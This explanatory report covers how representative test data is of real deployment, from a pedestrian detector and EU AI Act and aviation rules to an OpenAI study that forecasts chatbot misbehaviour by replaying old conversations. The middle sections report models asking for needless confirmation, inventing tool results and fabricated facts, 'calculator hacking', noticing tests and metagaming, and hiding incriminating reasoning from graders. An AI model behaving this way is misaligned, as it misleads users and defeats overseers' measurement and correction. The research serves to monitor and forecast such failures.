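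Reweighting a poor test set is still better than leaving it unweighted. For the set with 100 night pedestrians, the raw average was equivalent to only 80 random encounters, while the weighted average is equivalent to 300. But weights correct only for the variables used to compute them. The Household Pulse survey used strong weights, which reduced its 75,000 responses to the equivalent of about 16,000 by the formula above, and its estimate was still 14 points too high.

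### Conditions with no data at all

As the number of night tests falls towards zero, the weight of each one grows without limit and the effective sample size shrinks to nothing. With no night tests, there is nothing to weight, and the developer knows only that the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day, which contributes 0.6 points to the overall miss rate. Night driving could contribute from 0 to 40 points, so the overall rate is between 0.6% and 40.6%. Narrowing that range requires either night data or an argument from another source about how the detector behaves in the dark.

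A missing condition matters in proportion to its share of deployment. If snow accounts for 0.1% of encounters and the test set has none, snow can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate. That may be tolerable if the target miss rate is 2%, but not if it is 0.01%.

The same reasoning extends to conditions that nobody thought to list, provided the developer can draw encounters at random from deployment. If the developer examines 299 random encounters and every one belongs to a combination already in the test set, then by the bound for zero failures, combinations missing from the test set make up less than 1% of deployment, at 95% confidence. They can therefore add less than one percentage point to the failure rate. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require examining about 30,000 encounters, but the developer would not need to label the correct answers or run the model on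 them.

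## Can test conversations stand in for real use of a language model?

A developer can take a random sample of real use only once a system is deployed. Chatbot makers are well placed to do this because a new model usually replaces one that has already held millions of conversations. Researchers at OpenAI have tried replaying such conversations with the new model before its release.

### Why hand-built tests fall short

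A few limits on distance, angle and light define the operational design domain (ODD) of a runway detector. Nobody can write such a short list for a general-purpose language model, because it accepts any text and people use it for homework, contracts and medical worries. Each reply also depends on the whole conversation so far, the developer's hidden instructions and whatever the model's tools return. Recording the language, topic and length of every conversation would not be enough, because two requests can match on all three and still differ in whatever makes the model fail.

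Developers have relied heavily on prompts written or chosen for testing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes three faults of such tests.

The first problem is narrow coverage. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) rates seven well-known test suites for language models and agents on eight aspects of real use. The researchers judged that none of the seven meaningfully tests social context, such as a user who manipulates the model or claims authority they don't have.

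Deliberate selection can also make test conversations unrepresentative of real use. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" come from real conversations, but the company picked them because earlier models had answered them badly. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the prompts about harassment. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate of harassing replies was 0.063%, more than 300 times lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with a later model, says that error rates on such prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

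Oversampling hard cases is reasonable, as with the night images for the pedestrian detector, but the tester can correct for it only by knowing how much more likely each kind of case was to enter the test set. Nobody knows that for prompts collected because a model once failed on them. Testing on hard prompts can also underestimate the failure rate in real use. The Challenging Prompts on extremism produced no unsafe replies from any of four successive models, while the rate in real use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

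Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. Its behaviour then depends on a condition that is common in the dataset but rare in deployment.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their alternative deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take recent conversations with a model already in use, pick user messages from them at random, and delete everything after each chosen message.
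2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the grader (another language model, which labels each reply), and count. The share of replies with each misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

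Before releasing model X, a developer can measure r(X → Y), the rate when X answers conversations taken from model Y. The method uses this rate to estimate r(X), the rate when people actually use X.

In a random sample of past conversations, as in a random sample of images from cars in use, conditions that nobody has listed appear at about their true rate. The messages also come from real users, so they contain few of the cues that distinguish a test from real use.

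The simulation covers only one reply, however, so it does not show how the user would have responded to the new model or how the conversation would have continued. In the team's preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### What the team predicted

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as writing hateful replies or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

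For GPT-5.4, the team registered three hypotheses in advance. The first two were that the simulation would predict rates better than assuming nothing had changed since GPT-5.2, and better than an estimate from the Challenging Prompts. The third was that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

The last threshold uses the same reasoning as the bounds for tests with no failures. At a rate of 0.00286%, a sample of 700,000 replies contains 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. The team assumed there were at most ten new kinds, so the chance that at least one of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. They also assumed that their automated search finds every kind that appears at least ten times.

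There is little evidence for that second assumption. In the releases studied, the team knew of only one significant new misalignment in ChatGPT, which they named calculator hacking. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later search of simulated conversations showed that this method would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found nothing new.

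### How good the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Nine categories also had Challenging Prompts, so the two methods could be compared in 27 cases over three changes of model. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases with a change that large.

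The 13 cases are a small sample, and three of them concern extremism. The Challenging Prompts gave 0% for every model on extremism, so they predicted no change and were wrong in all three cases. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. With extremism and the small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

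Predicting the size of each rate was harder. To score a forecast p, the team counted the misbehaving replies, K, among N real ones and computed

−(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N.

A forecast gets a lower, better score when it makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

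| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation very accurately forecast the rate for tool results, including a threefold increase that a developer who assumed unchanged rates would have missed. But it predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, and they became more common instead. These two categories almost cancel out in the average score. The simulation also underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold, so assuming unchanged rates scores better on average.

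Across three releases, the logarithms of the predicted and real rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it seems, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 if GPT-5.2's rates are used as the predictions instead.

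Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this pattern follows from how the categories are grouped, because a forecast of "no change" must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less than that in the second. Nobody knows before release which group a category will fall into. The direction results are better evidence that the method is useful.

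The simulation scored better than the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The estimate from the Challenging Prompts was weak because, for each category, the team fitted a two-parameter line to only three earlier models. For non-violent crime, that estimate was 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4.

The timing of the forecasts and later corrections weaken this result further. The team registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they looked at the outcomes. They then corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, which raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047 for the comparison with Challenging Prompts and from 0.20 to 0.66 for the one with unchanged rates. Because they made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the 0.047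 as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not significantly beat either rival method (p = 0.13 and p = 0.64).

### Why the test environment mattered more than the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the product faithfully. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. The total error then splits exactly:

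r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

In the first bracket, only the source of the conversations differs. In the second, the same model answers the same kind of conversation, so any difference comes from the environment, meaning the software that runs the model, its settings and its tools. The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

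The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, this implies that the environment alone accounts for a factor of at least eight. The team suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this mismatch.

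In their dataset standard, Cappi and colleagues likewise tell developers to collect images with the equipment and processing used in operation. The mismatch is easier to overlook with language models because the conversations are real. Comparing prompts by topic or by any of the usual distance measures would not have revealed any problem with the input to the calculator-hacking forecast.

The choice of conversations still has some effect. The GPT-5.4 forecast used GPT-5.2 conversations from December and January to predict rates in mid-March. The team later examined week-to-week changes and found that the typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI also updated its hidden instructions during those periods, so changing use may not be the only cause. The team now thinks the most recent conversations may be a better choice than a long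 window.

### Detecting a test as a measure of distance

For GPT-5.2, the team measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records of the model's work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. A monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts against its developers' intentions). Another looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

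| Measure | Hand-built tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies it as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| Model writes that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The hand-built tests often contained obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the copy misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

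The first row of the table is a classifier two-sample test, though the team did not call it that. The two shares differ by 93.5 percentage points (98.9% − 5.4%), so the total variation distance between the tests and real use is at least 0.93. For the simulated conversations, the same classifier gives a lower bound of no more than 0.09. That is encouraging, but another classifier might find differences that this one missed. The comparison also used GPT-5.2's own conversations, which is easier than forecasting a new model's behavior from an old model's conversations.

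A distance this large may not matter if the model behaves the same way in both settings. If its behavior differs, adding more test prompts of the same kind won't correct the estimate. Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of conversations that look real and 0.1% of those that look like tests. A suite in which 99% of the prompts look like tests would give a rate of about 0.11%. Reweighting the results could correct this in principle, but a suite of 1,000 prompts would contain only about ten that look real, and the model would most likely not deceive in any of them.

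Williams and colleagues found signs that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Their monitors judged that this awareness had influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. But the monitors have access only to what the model writes, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports in its safety overview that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and that the two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog review that quotes this overview, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the similar scores as a sign of lost ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. He adds that, unless OpenAI changes course, one should assume future Astra models always know when they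 are being tested. The increased signs of evaluation awareness do not establish that much, but they do make an unchanged score weaker evidence than it was for the older model.

### Agents that use tools

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and send requests over a network. To replay the task, a developer needs the files and services as they were at the time. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be more realistic, but the model could then cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

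Williams and colleagues had a second language model stand in for the tools and write the response to each call. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The stand-in could look at four things:

- the record of the original task, including any tool failures that occurred;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands;
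- a database of past tool calls and their responses;
- read-only versions of network services.

A judge, also a language model, then saw the original ending of a task next to the simulated one and had to say which was real. It picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time when the stand-in had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the stand-in had all of them. A judge that could not tell the two apart would pick the simulated ending 50% of the time.

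That is strong progress on the part of the problem that caused the largest errors for ChatGPT. But the team tuned the stand-in against this judge over eight rounds, while also improving the judge, and a different judge might still spot the difference. The sample included only tasks for which they had the complete code. The original record also helps least when the new model takes a different path from the old one, which is how a dangerous new habit might start.

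OpenAI has since used the method for a model release. The GPT-6 Astra document reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The new model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

### A public substitute for private logs

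Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations. To find out how much this matters, the team repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

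Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

The graders for deception normally read the new model's replies and its private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see either. When the graders read only the replies, the average error for this group of misbehaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

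WildChat adds little for OpenAI itself, because reusing GPT-5.2's real rates as a forecast for GPT-5.4 gives a typical error of about 1.8-fold (the geometric mean over the 20 categories). Outsiders don't have those rates, so an estimate within a factor of two or three is useful to them. It would distinguish a misbehaviour that affects one reply in 400 from one that affects one in 20,000.

It is unknown whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models, because all its conversations come from ChatGPT. It also contains little that resembles an agent's work. Only the developers could settle the question, by making the same comparison with their own logs and publishing the results, as Williams and colleagues encourage them to do.

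### What past conversations leave out

The team used data only from users who let OpenAI use it to improve its models. Except in the Codex experiment, they excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, Codex, and all use of the models through other companies' software. They also had to exclude conversations with attached files.

The check after release applies the same filter, so it can't reveal errors about the traffic left out. Suppose the forecast is 20 cases per 100,000 replies and the filtered conversations confirm it exactly. If the other traffic makes up 30% of all use and has a rate of 100 per 100,000, the overall rate is

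0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44,

more than twice the confirmed forecast.

Grader errors can go unnoticed in the same way. If the grader wrongly flags one innocent reply in 10,000, it adds 10 cases per 100,000 to both the forecast and the later measurement. The two would still agree, even though most of the flagged cases would be false for many of the rarer misbehaviours. Graders can also miss real cases. This is a growing worry for deception, because graders look for it in the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information there.

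People also change what they ask when a model can do more. If a new model can manage a user's bank account and the old one could not, no old conversation contains such a request, and reweighting the old conversations cannot add it. The four GPT-5 releases were fairly similar, so the study does not show how well the method would work after a large increase in ability. A developer has to test new abilities separately and keep measuring after release.

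Simulations can also miss failures because they are very rare. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which failures are more likely, then correcting the measured failure rate for the oversampling. If 90% of the failures occurred in a recognisable 1% of conversations, a million conversations from that 1% would contain about nine of them. The developer would multiply the measured rate by 0.01 to get the contribution of those conversations to the overall failure rate. This requires knowing roughly which kinds of conversation produce the failures, which is hardest for failures that nobody has seen yet.

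### Tasks collected from companies

Someone without logs can ask the people who deploy the systems for tasks. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their core business. The tasks cover six fields, from recruitment to clinical research. In one task, the agent reads 24 applications for an internship and selects six candidates, and its score depends on how closely its choices match the company's actual interview list.

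The researchers spent about a month with each company. They watched the work, agreed on a part of it that could stand alone as a task, and collected or constructed the correct results with the company's experts. They kept the instructions as vague as the originals. A clinical data company first described its need as converting Word documents into a structured file format. In the meetings, the researchers learned that the agent would have to work out the phases of a trial, the rules that trigger each visit, the matching form fields and the constraints on them. A test based on the first description would have covered a much easier job.

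The best of 14 combinations of model and agent software scored 64.4 out of 100. It paired the model Claude Opus 4.6 with the software Claude Code. With the same model, Codex scored 53.5, so a test of the model alone would not represent the product that a company deploys. (These models are a generation or more behind the current ones, so the scores themselves are out of date.)

The tasks are real, but their proportions don't match those of any deployment. The overall score weights the six fields equally, whether a field has 11 tasks or 23. A company can substitute its own weights, which can change which product scores higher. With both products running Opus 4.6, Claude Code scores 64.4 overall and its rival Cursor scores 61.9. But for a company that does half its work in recruitment and half in procurement, Cursor leads by 63.5 to 59.6, based on the published scores.

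Neither gap is certain. Lu and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of ±1.8 points for the best combination, from three runs, but this equals the standard deviation of the runs. The usual formula for the mean of three runs gives about ±4.5. Even the wider interval covers only the variation from repeating the same 94 tasks, not how much the score would change with tasks from seven other companies. The researchers preferred partners that had long, complex work and were willing to share data, and such companies may not be typical.

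During the project, several companies raised their standards as the agents improved. The same report on the same documents could therefore pass one month and fail the next, which is a concept shift. A fixed set of tasks would not show this shift, however closely the tasks matched the original work.

### Sampling by frequency and by risk

Qi and colleagues object that a test which mirrors ordinary use contains too few dangerous situations. They propose dividing possible scenarios into regions by type of task, tools, length, social setting and severity of consequences. The tester estimates how often the situations in each region arise and how much harm a failure would do, then gives more attention to regions that score high on either. Qi and colleagues also favour scenarios that combine several pressures, such as a faulty tool and an impatient user.

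The score is a weighted average of the results over all scenarios. It estimates average performance in deployment if the weights match how often each scenario occurs there. Giving dangerous scenarios extra weight makes the score a measure of risk and no longer a pure estimate of average performance, as stated in the paper.

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a routine request with severity 1 makes up 99.9% of use and fails 1% of the time, and a dangerous one with severity 5 makes up 0.1% and fails half the time. The failure rate in deployment is 1.05%. Weighting the two by severity alone gives

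(1 × 1% + 5 × 50%) / 6 = 42%.

Weighting by frequency times severity gives 1.2%. All three figures describe the same system, so a report should give the results and both sets of weights separately to let readers calculate whichever average they need.

The published demonstration weights failures by severity alone. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios with invented data and five simulated tools, rated each from 1 to 5 for severity, and ran 13 models on them. The severity-weighted failure score ranged from 0.15 to 0.59. Many scenarios are deliberate traps, such as a request, with a plausible excuse, to send confidential files to an outside auditor. The scores help compare models and find weaknesses. For example, 10 of the 13 models failed more than half of the scenarios about unauthorised actions and leaks, while nearly all handled routine tasks well. The scores don't measure how often any of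 these models would fail in real use, because nobody estimated how often such requests occur.

Qi and colleagues name deployment logs as the next step. A developer who has them could label a random sample of conversations to estimate what share falls in each region, then run most of the tests in the dangerous regions and weight the results by those shares. An expert would still have to guess the frequency of any region that never appears in the logs, such as attacks on a newly added tool.

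## What must be documented, and who checks it?

OpenAI could check its forecasts against real use because it had both the old conversations and the new ones. Regulators, customers and independent testers usually have neither, so they have to judge a dataset from the developer's written record. That record therefore needs enough detail for an outsider to repeat the comparison with deployment conditions.

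### What a dataset record should contain

Eight items cover most of what an outsider needs. The middle column shows what the manufacturer of the pedestrian detector might write.

| Item | Entry for the detector's test set | Use to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Detecting pedestrians on public roads, by day and at night | Shows which conditions the data should cover |
| Source and dates | Three test cars in one city, April to August | Hints at missing places and seasons |
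| Selection and exclusions | Random choice of encounters; the team then dropped 50 night pedestrians whose images were too dark to label | Shows whether hard cases are missing |
| Equipment | Camera, lens, mounting height, compression, software version | Allows comparison with the cars on sale |
| Counts by condition | 900 by day, 75 at night on lit streets, 25 at night on unlit roads | Gives the distance from deployment and the precision in each condition |
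| Origin of the reference distribution | 40% at night, from 100 logged encounters | Shows how uncertain the 40% is |
| Known gaps | No images of dusk | Shows what remains untested |
| Later changes | New lens in October | Shows whether old results still apply |

An outsider can check some entries against others. For example, the manufacturer lists dusk as a known gap but not snow, even though the cars recorded only from April to August and probably encountered no snow.

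The 50 exclusions matter a great deal. The detector missed eight of the 100 night pedestrians that remained, which gave the overall miss rate of 3.8%. If it would have found all 50 of the others, its night miss rate is 8 / 150 and its overall rate is 2.7%. If it would have missed all 50, the night rate is 58 / 150 and the overall rate is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 38.7% = 16.1%.

The team reasonably dropped images that nobody could label with confidence, but cars on the road still have to handle dark scenes. A reader can work out the range from 2.7% to 16.1% only if the record includes how many images were excluded and in which conditions.

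### From datasheets to draft standards

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset should come with a document like the datasheets that accompany electronic components. The questions in it cover why the dataset was made, what it contains, how the makers collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. One question is whether the data are a representative sample of a larger set, and how the makers checked. That larger set need not match the conditions in which someone later uses a system, so a developer could complete a datasheet perfectly without learning about those conditions, such as how much driving happens at night.

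STANDING Together, a December 2024 set of 29 recommendations for health data, had more than 350 contributors from 58 countries. It deals with this by dividing the work between the people who compile a dataset and the people who use it to build or test a system. Under the recommendations, compilers should describe which patients are in the dataset, which are missing, and what its limitations are, and users should compare the dataset with the patients they intend to serve. This division seems right, because a hospital that releases a million X-rays can't foresee every product that someone will train on them.

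NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency, plans templates for both datasets and models. It covers documents for the public and notes that the choice of fields depends on earlier questions, such as who the interested parties are. A regulator may need file-level records that a company would not publish.

Public documents can lack much of the information a buyer needs. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examines gaps in the public summaries of AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. It proposes adding a fixed section on trustworthiness to each summary, with headings such as the six principles of the FUTURE-AI guideline for medical AI, which include fairness and traceability. It also recommends that manufacturers describe how they will detect changes in the patient population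 after release and monitor performance in subgroups.

### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets data requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components of products and a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 10(3) requires training, validation and test sets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, judged by the system's intended purpose (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*).

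The article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". On a plain reading, "to the best extent possible" qualifies only the requirements about errors and completeness, so it would not excuse a provider who tried hard to find representative data and failed.

The paragraph also requires "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A combination of datasets may meet the requirements. For example, the detector's manufacturer could add 500 night pedestrians to its 1,000 test pedestrians, raising the night share to 600 / 1,500, or 40%. But a loose reading of the rule on combining datasets might let a good training set make up for a poor test set, which would defeat the purpose of testing.

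Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test sets all to be representative. For systems developed without training, the requirement applies only to test data. The 2021 white paper on certification left open whether only the test set should have to be representative, because the aviation and rail engineers who wrote it could not agree.

Article 10(4) also requires the data to take into account features particular to the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of intended use. For instance, a provider who plans to sell a diagnostic system to rural clinics could not rely on data from city teaching hospitals without considering how patients and equipment differ between the two.

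Because both paragraphs refer to *intended* use, they fit the operational design domain (ODD) better than the target operational domain (TOD). If a provider stated that a system was for daylight only, daytime data might satisfy Article 10 even if some customers used the system after dark. The Act addresses that problem elsewhere by requiring providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse in their risk management.

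Cars and aircraft come under their own safety laws, so Article 10 does not apply directly to the pedestrian detector or the runway detector. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, explains that these sectoral laws will later incorporate corresponding requirements.

### The missing standard and the new dates

A draft technical standard, prEN 18284, is supposed to spell out what "sufficiently representative" means. According to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Following the draft does not give a provider a legal presumption of conformity, because a European standard does that only once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal.

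Davenport, who leads the group drafting the standard, outlined the June 2025 version. It had chapters on governance, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and use. The chapter on use included the "semantic independence" of test data, which presumably means that test cases should differ in content from the training cases as well as being in separate files. He also asked for more help, especially on governance and the life cycle of datasets.

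The European Union gave the delay in preparing standards as one reason for changing the timetable. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10, now do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Changes in where or how people use a system do not end the exemption. A system sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt even if its users changed so much that its test data no longer represented them.

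The 2026 regulation may make it easier to check whether a dataset represents different ethnic groups. This requires recording ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amended Act extends the permission to organisations that deploy these systems, so a hospital could check a purchased model on its own patients. Davenport's group left the original permission out of its draft, partly because nobody knew how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

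### What aviation requires

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has described its expectations in much more detail. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024 as Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, divides the work on data into numbered objectives. The guidance is not binding, but a company seeking approval can use it to see what EASA is likely to want. Stefani and colleagues describe the last objective in the table, DM-08.

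| Objective | What the applicant should do | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Write requirements for the data, including origin, accuracy, labelling, completeness, representativeness and independence between sets | Requirements for each parameter of the ODD |
| DA-07 | Validate those requirements | Review by experts in the aircraft system and in the learned component |
| DM-01 | Collect data that fit the ODD and the requirements | A list of sources, and the sampling method |
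| DM-06 | Divide the data into separate training, validation and test sets | Particular attention to the test set |
| DM-07 | Verify the data at every stage | Counts in each region of the input space, statistical tests, tracing to the source, checks for overlap |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the test set covers the whole ODD | Evidence of completeness and representativeness |

EASA describes data as representative when it is sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently" from the input space. The word "uniformly" is confusing because the right distribution is rarely uniform.

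The guidance tells applicants to set requirements for their method of checking representativeness before they choose it. Otherwise they could try several measures and report only the most favorable result. For example, the detector's test set scored better on KL divergence than on Cramér's V.

EASA also describes a way to test the check. The applicant runs it on some datasets known to come from the right distribution and some known not to. The check should accept the first group and reject the second. If it accepts a set of street images with no night scenes, then its accepting the real test set is weak evidence that the set is representative. This trial takes little work because it needs no labels.

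For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the training or validation sets, though EASA may relax this for applications where failure would do little harm. This is a weak minimum, because near-identical video frames count as different data points. The "semantic independence" in the European draft standard appears to address this. EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data added for situations such as flight beyond the aircraft's normal limits. It warns that correcting the training data after a failed test may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new one.

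Binding rules are not yet in place. EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and presents it as a response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 10. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that training, validation and test data must "accurately represent the conditions under which the system will operate", which is stricter than Article 10's "sufficiently representative". Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each part of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* still described the agency as moving towards such requirements.

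EASA has drafted Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Because such a system generates its own training data as it learns, an assessor has no fixed training set to compare with the ODD and needs to check whether the simulator represents the ODD instead.

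### What happened when teams tried to comply

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find methods that would satisfy these objectives. *MLEAP Final Report*, which Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues delivered in May 2024, describes the results. The team came from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. They identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and reviewed over 80 references. They tested the most promising methods first on a small practice dataset, then on larger familiar ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

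Most of the methods gave some useful information about tables and images, but none could isolate the effect of even a few of the factors, partly because most were designed for other purposes. Galibert and colleagues call the results "fuzzy" and conclude that experts have to interpret them and that no single method is enough for any problem. For speech, they compared recordings by numerical features from a neural network and got nothing helpful.

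The failure on speech is awkward because EASA itself uses accents as an example of the diversity among users that a dataset should reflect. The project's recordings included English spoken with French and Chinese accents. Until a better method exists, a developer probably has to label the accents by hand and count them.

In guidance written two months earlier, EASA had expected the project to supply criteria for how and when to use each method. The project produced a table for selecting methods. It also produced a general approach in which engineers first specify the data from the ODD and then use the trained model's errors to improve the data. But the team say their work is not prescriptive. An applicant therefore cannot show that a dataset is representative just by submitting one number from an approved tool. The record must also name the experts who interpreted the results and give their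 reasons.

Stefani and colleagues compared collision-avoidance data with assumed distributions, but met the objectives only in part. They assumed, without checking, that the training and test data were independent samples. Their simulations record many successive moments of each flight, so a reviewer would want to know whether moments from the same flight appear in both sets.

Access to real flight data is another obstacle. Halldale quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as insisting that companies use data from pilots' work only with the pilots' collective consent. If pilots at some airlines consent and others refuse, the flights in the dataset may differ from those left out.

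JARVIS (2026), a European project that built three digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports, published a white paper on its experience of creating datasets. It treats representativeness as one part of a process that runs from collecting data to maintaining them for years, and it emphasises governance, version control and bias monitoring. The LARD runway dataset illustrates the need for version control. Its makers changed the ODD between versions, so a claim that a set of images represents "the ODD" is meaningless without version numbers for both the images and the ODD.

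### How a review can work

Rules about independent datasets can still allow the engineers who tune the detector to choose its test images, and they may unintentionally drop the ones it handles badly. It is safer for other people to collect and label the test set without seeing the detector's outputs. The reviewer should belong to neither group and should not report to the manager responsible for the launch date. The more harm a failure could do, the more independent of the company the reviewer must be.

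EASA (2026) suggests questions for aviation authorities, such as how the applicant selected and labelled its datasets, what audit access the authority needs, and which parts may need independent assessment. For the pedestrian detector, a review could go like this:

1. **Fix the criteria.** Before seeing any results, the reviewer writes down the deployment conditions, the distance measures and the acceptable miss rate.
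2. **Sample the records.** The reviewer traces a random sample back to the original recordings and labels it again. The 100 night pedestrians are few enough to check one by one. For the 900 by day, 59 random records without an error would show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% are wrong.
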